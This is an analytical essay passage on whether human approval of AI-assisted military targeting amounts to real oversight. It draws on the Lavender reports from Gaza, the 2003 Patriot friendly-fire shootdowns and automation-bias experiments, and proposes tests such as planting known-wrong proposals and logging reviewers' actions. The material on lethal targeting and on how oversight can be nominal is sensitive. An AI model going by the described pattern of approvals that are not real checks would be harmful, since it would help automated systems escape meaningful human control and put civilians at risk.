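The main weakness of the 10 per cent error rate is that it depends on whom the army counted as a militant. The sample of several hundred was large enough to estimate the rate to within a few percentage points. But a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the developers and the checkers both used a broad definition, the checkers could have confirmed 90 per cent of Lavender's selections even if many of those people were not fighters. If the 10 per cent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

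Checking a target's sex would do little about this, because it catches an error only if the system has marked a woman. The check would miss a male civil defence worker who has the same name as a fighter, or a man using a fighter's old phone.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army could have had that rule even if officers were spending 20 seconds on each name. The claim about the database is harder to accept, because a week later the *Guardian* reported on a 2023 talk in which a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that found new members of armed groups by their resemblance to known ones. He also said that people made the final decisions.

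It is therefore fairly well established that Israeli intelligence had software for ranking people as suspected militants. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent rest on anonymous testimony. The officers seem to have had direct knowledge, and some of them described their own conduct unfavourably, which makes the testimony more credible. But only the army's logs could show how typical 20 seconds was.

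Even less is established about the 2026 fighting in Iran. *Small Wars Journal* treats AI-assisted targeting there as fact and says that under current American concepts a human keeps authority over the final decision. The Pentagon official who spoke to Bloomberg similarly claimed that people were in the loop. These statements indicate who may refuse a proposal, but not how long anyone spent on one, what else he looked at, or how often he refused. Without those facts, nobody can say whether approval in Iran was any more thorough than what the officers described in Gaza.

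### The Patriot shootdowns

The evidence is better for two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, because the dead were allies and their governments investigated. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received no reply. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had limited information from other units.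 The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew were in the loop and made a conscious choice, in what they believed was self-defence, but they had almost no way to check the classification. The missing signal seemed to confirm it, although it was equally consistent with a fault in the aircraft's equipment or the crew's own.

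Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his plane as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crews to make the launchers ready, meaning that they should prepare to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode and had already identified a threat, the order caused it to launch as soon as it was ready, even though the officer had not decided to fire.

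The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, trusting even a very accurate system is dangerous. Suppose a system recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over that campaign it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" it reported would be friendly aircraft.

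### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, brought the idea into the debate about weapons with a 2004 paper on decision aids for situations where time is short. She argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard evidence against it or never look for any.

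In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, eighty students did a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Half had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions, and the experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but the computer might not be. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while those without a computer noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

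For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

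This would be a problem for armies that give operators a short course on a new system, but Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI, and those who had chosen to learn about it may have differed in other ways. Testing the effect of a short course would require giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments in which more than 500 people did a task more like a decision to kill. They saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark. They had to say which it showed and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision most of the time. They were right about 70 per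 cent of the time before hearing from the robot and about half the time afterwards.

Changing one's mind isn't a bias in itself. If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent, the person should usually give way. Holbrook's participants went wrong because the robot's advice was worthless, and they had no way of finding that out. An officer looking at a proposed strike may also be unable to tell whether a machine's advice is good, since he rarely learns afterwards whether the dead man was a fighter.

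### From students to soldiers

Most of these participants were civilians who spent an hour or less on an unfamiliar task in which nobody could die. Soldiers have training and know that mistakes kill people, so they might be more careful. But they also work long shifts, and their commanders may want a certain number of targets by evening, so it isn't obvious whether they would be more or less careful than the participants.

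In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although in interviews they said that such a message would not be enough by itself. About two-thirds later remembered seeing some other sign of fire that was never there. Pilots with more flying experience did no better.

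None of this gives a figure that applies to Gaza or Iran. The 65 per cent in Skitka's experiment depended on how the screen looked, how busy the students were and how often the computer had been right. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Automation bias is a common objection to decision support systems, but it hardly applies to a munition that attacks without human approval. A tool that summarises reports may also mislead people differently from one that draws a red box round a truck.

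Students, airline pilots and, it seems, the Patriot crews all followed the same pattern of acting on a machine's classification when other evidence was missing, hard to get, or in plain view but ignored. An army that claims its officers do better would need to test them on its own system.

### A thousand proposals

To see why such a test matters, suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 900 on the right people and 100 on the wrong people. The table compares what happens in this invented example without review, with reviewers who catch 10 per cent of the errors, with reviewers who catch 60 per cent, and with reviewers who refuse every tenth proposal without reading it.

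| Reviewers | Wrong proposals refused | Right proposals refused | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Catch 10% of errors | 10 | 0 | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Catch 60% of errors | 60 | 0 | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| Refuse every tenth unread | 10 | 90 | 900 | 90 | 10% |

In every row except the first, an army could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike. Reviewers who catch 10 per cent prevent 10 wrong strikes out of 100, but the software still almost entirely determines who is attacked.

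The last row is a warning about refusal rates. Those reviewers turn down 100 proposals, more than anyone else in the table, and yet the strikes they approve are exactly as likely to be wrong as if nobody had reviewed them. If *c* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers refuse and *f* is the share of right ones, the share of approved strikes that are wrong is

100(1 − c) / [100(1 − c) + 900(1 − f)]

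This is lower than the original 10 per cent only if *c* is greater than *f*, meaning that reviewers are more likely to refuse a wrong proposal than a right one.

Reviewing 1,000 proposals at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. If catching 60 per cent of the errors required ten minutes per proposal, the review would take about 167 hours, or 21 working days for one officer. The longer review would prevent 50 more wrong strikes, with a little over three hours of extra work for each one prevented. Very few people would think that too much work, but a commander with one reviewer and a list that changes daily might decide that he doesn't have the time.

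Improving the software could also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. If reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss 35 of the 500 errors in 1,000 proposals from poor software, and 3 of the 10 errors in 1,000 proposals from good software. There would still be far fewer wrong strikes with the better software, but people would have more reason to rely on it, and reviewers would catch a smaller share of its errors.

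### What would show that an approval is a decision

An officer who approves a list of 50 names without reading it has made a decision, but not about any particular man on the list. A good test of whether he decided that one man should be attacked is whether he would have refused if that man had been the wrong target. If he would have approved the strike regardless, his approval doesn't depend on anything about the man.

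The officer's answer can depend on the facts only if he has some access to them apart from the proposal. Recent video of the house would help, as would a report from a source the software had not used. A second screen that repeats the software's conclusion doesn't help, and neither does a confidence score from the same software. A second officer may add very little if he looks at the same screen. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that crews of two made about as many automation errors as people working alone.

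He also needs enough time to compare this information with the proposal. How much time is enough depends on what he already knows. Thirty seconds might be enough for an officer who has been watching a house all morning and only has to confirm that no children have arrived. An hour would not be enough for an officer who has only a name, because he has nothing to check it against. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also supports this.

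Finally, the officer must be able to refuse in practice. If his superior questions every refusal but never an approval, he will soon learn to approve. Making people answer for mistakes can help. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka's team found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance. But an officer who must answer for approvals without the time or information to check them is a moral crumple zone, and blaming him won't make him better at spotting errors.

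A reviewer who refuses few proposals may still be checking them carefully. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer will approve 999. Testing whether a reviewer catches wrong proposals requires showing him some. Airport security agencies do this by inserting fake images of guns and bombs into the X-rays that screeners check. An army could add proposals it knows to be wrong to its officers' lists, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from acting on them. Given 20 such proposals, a reviewer who catches 10 per cent of errors would be expected to refuse about two, and one who catches 60 per cent about 12. The army would also have to check how many sound proposals he refused, because an officer who simply refuses every tenth proposal would also catch some of the wrong ones.

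The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. If the planted ones were all women, the officers Abraham interviewed would have caught nearly all of them.

Approvals are in one way easier to investigate than autonomous strikes. A drone without a data link may leave no record of why it dived, but software that presents proposals to an officer can log when he opened each one, what else he looked at and whether he refused. If the army kept those logs and handed them over, an outside investigator could learn from them whether 20 seconds was typical.
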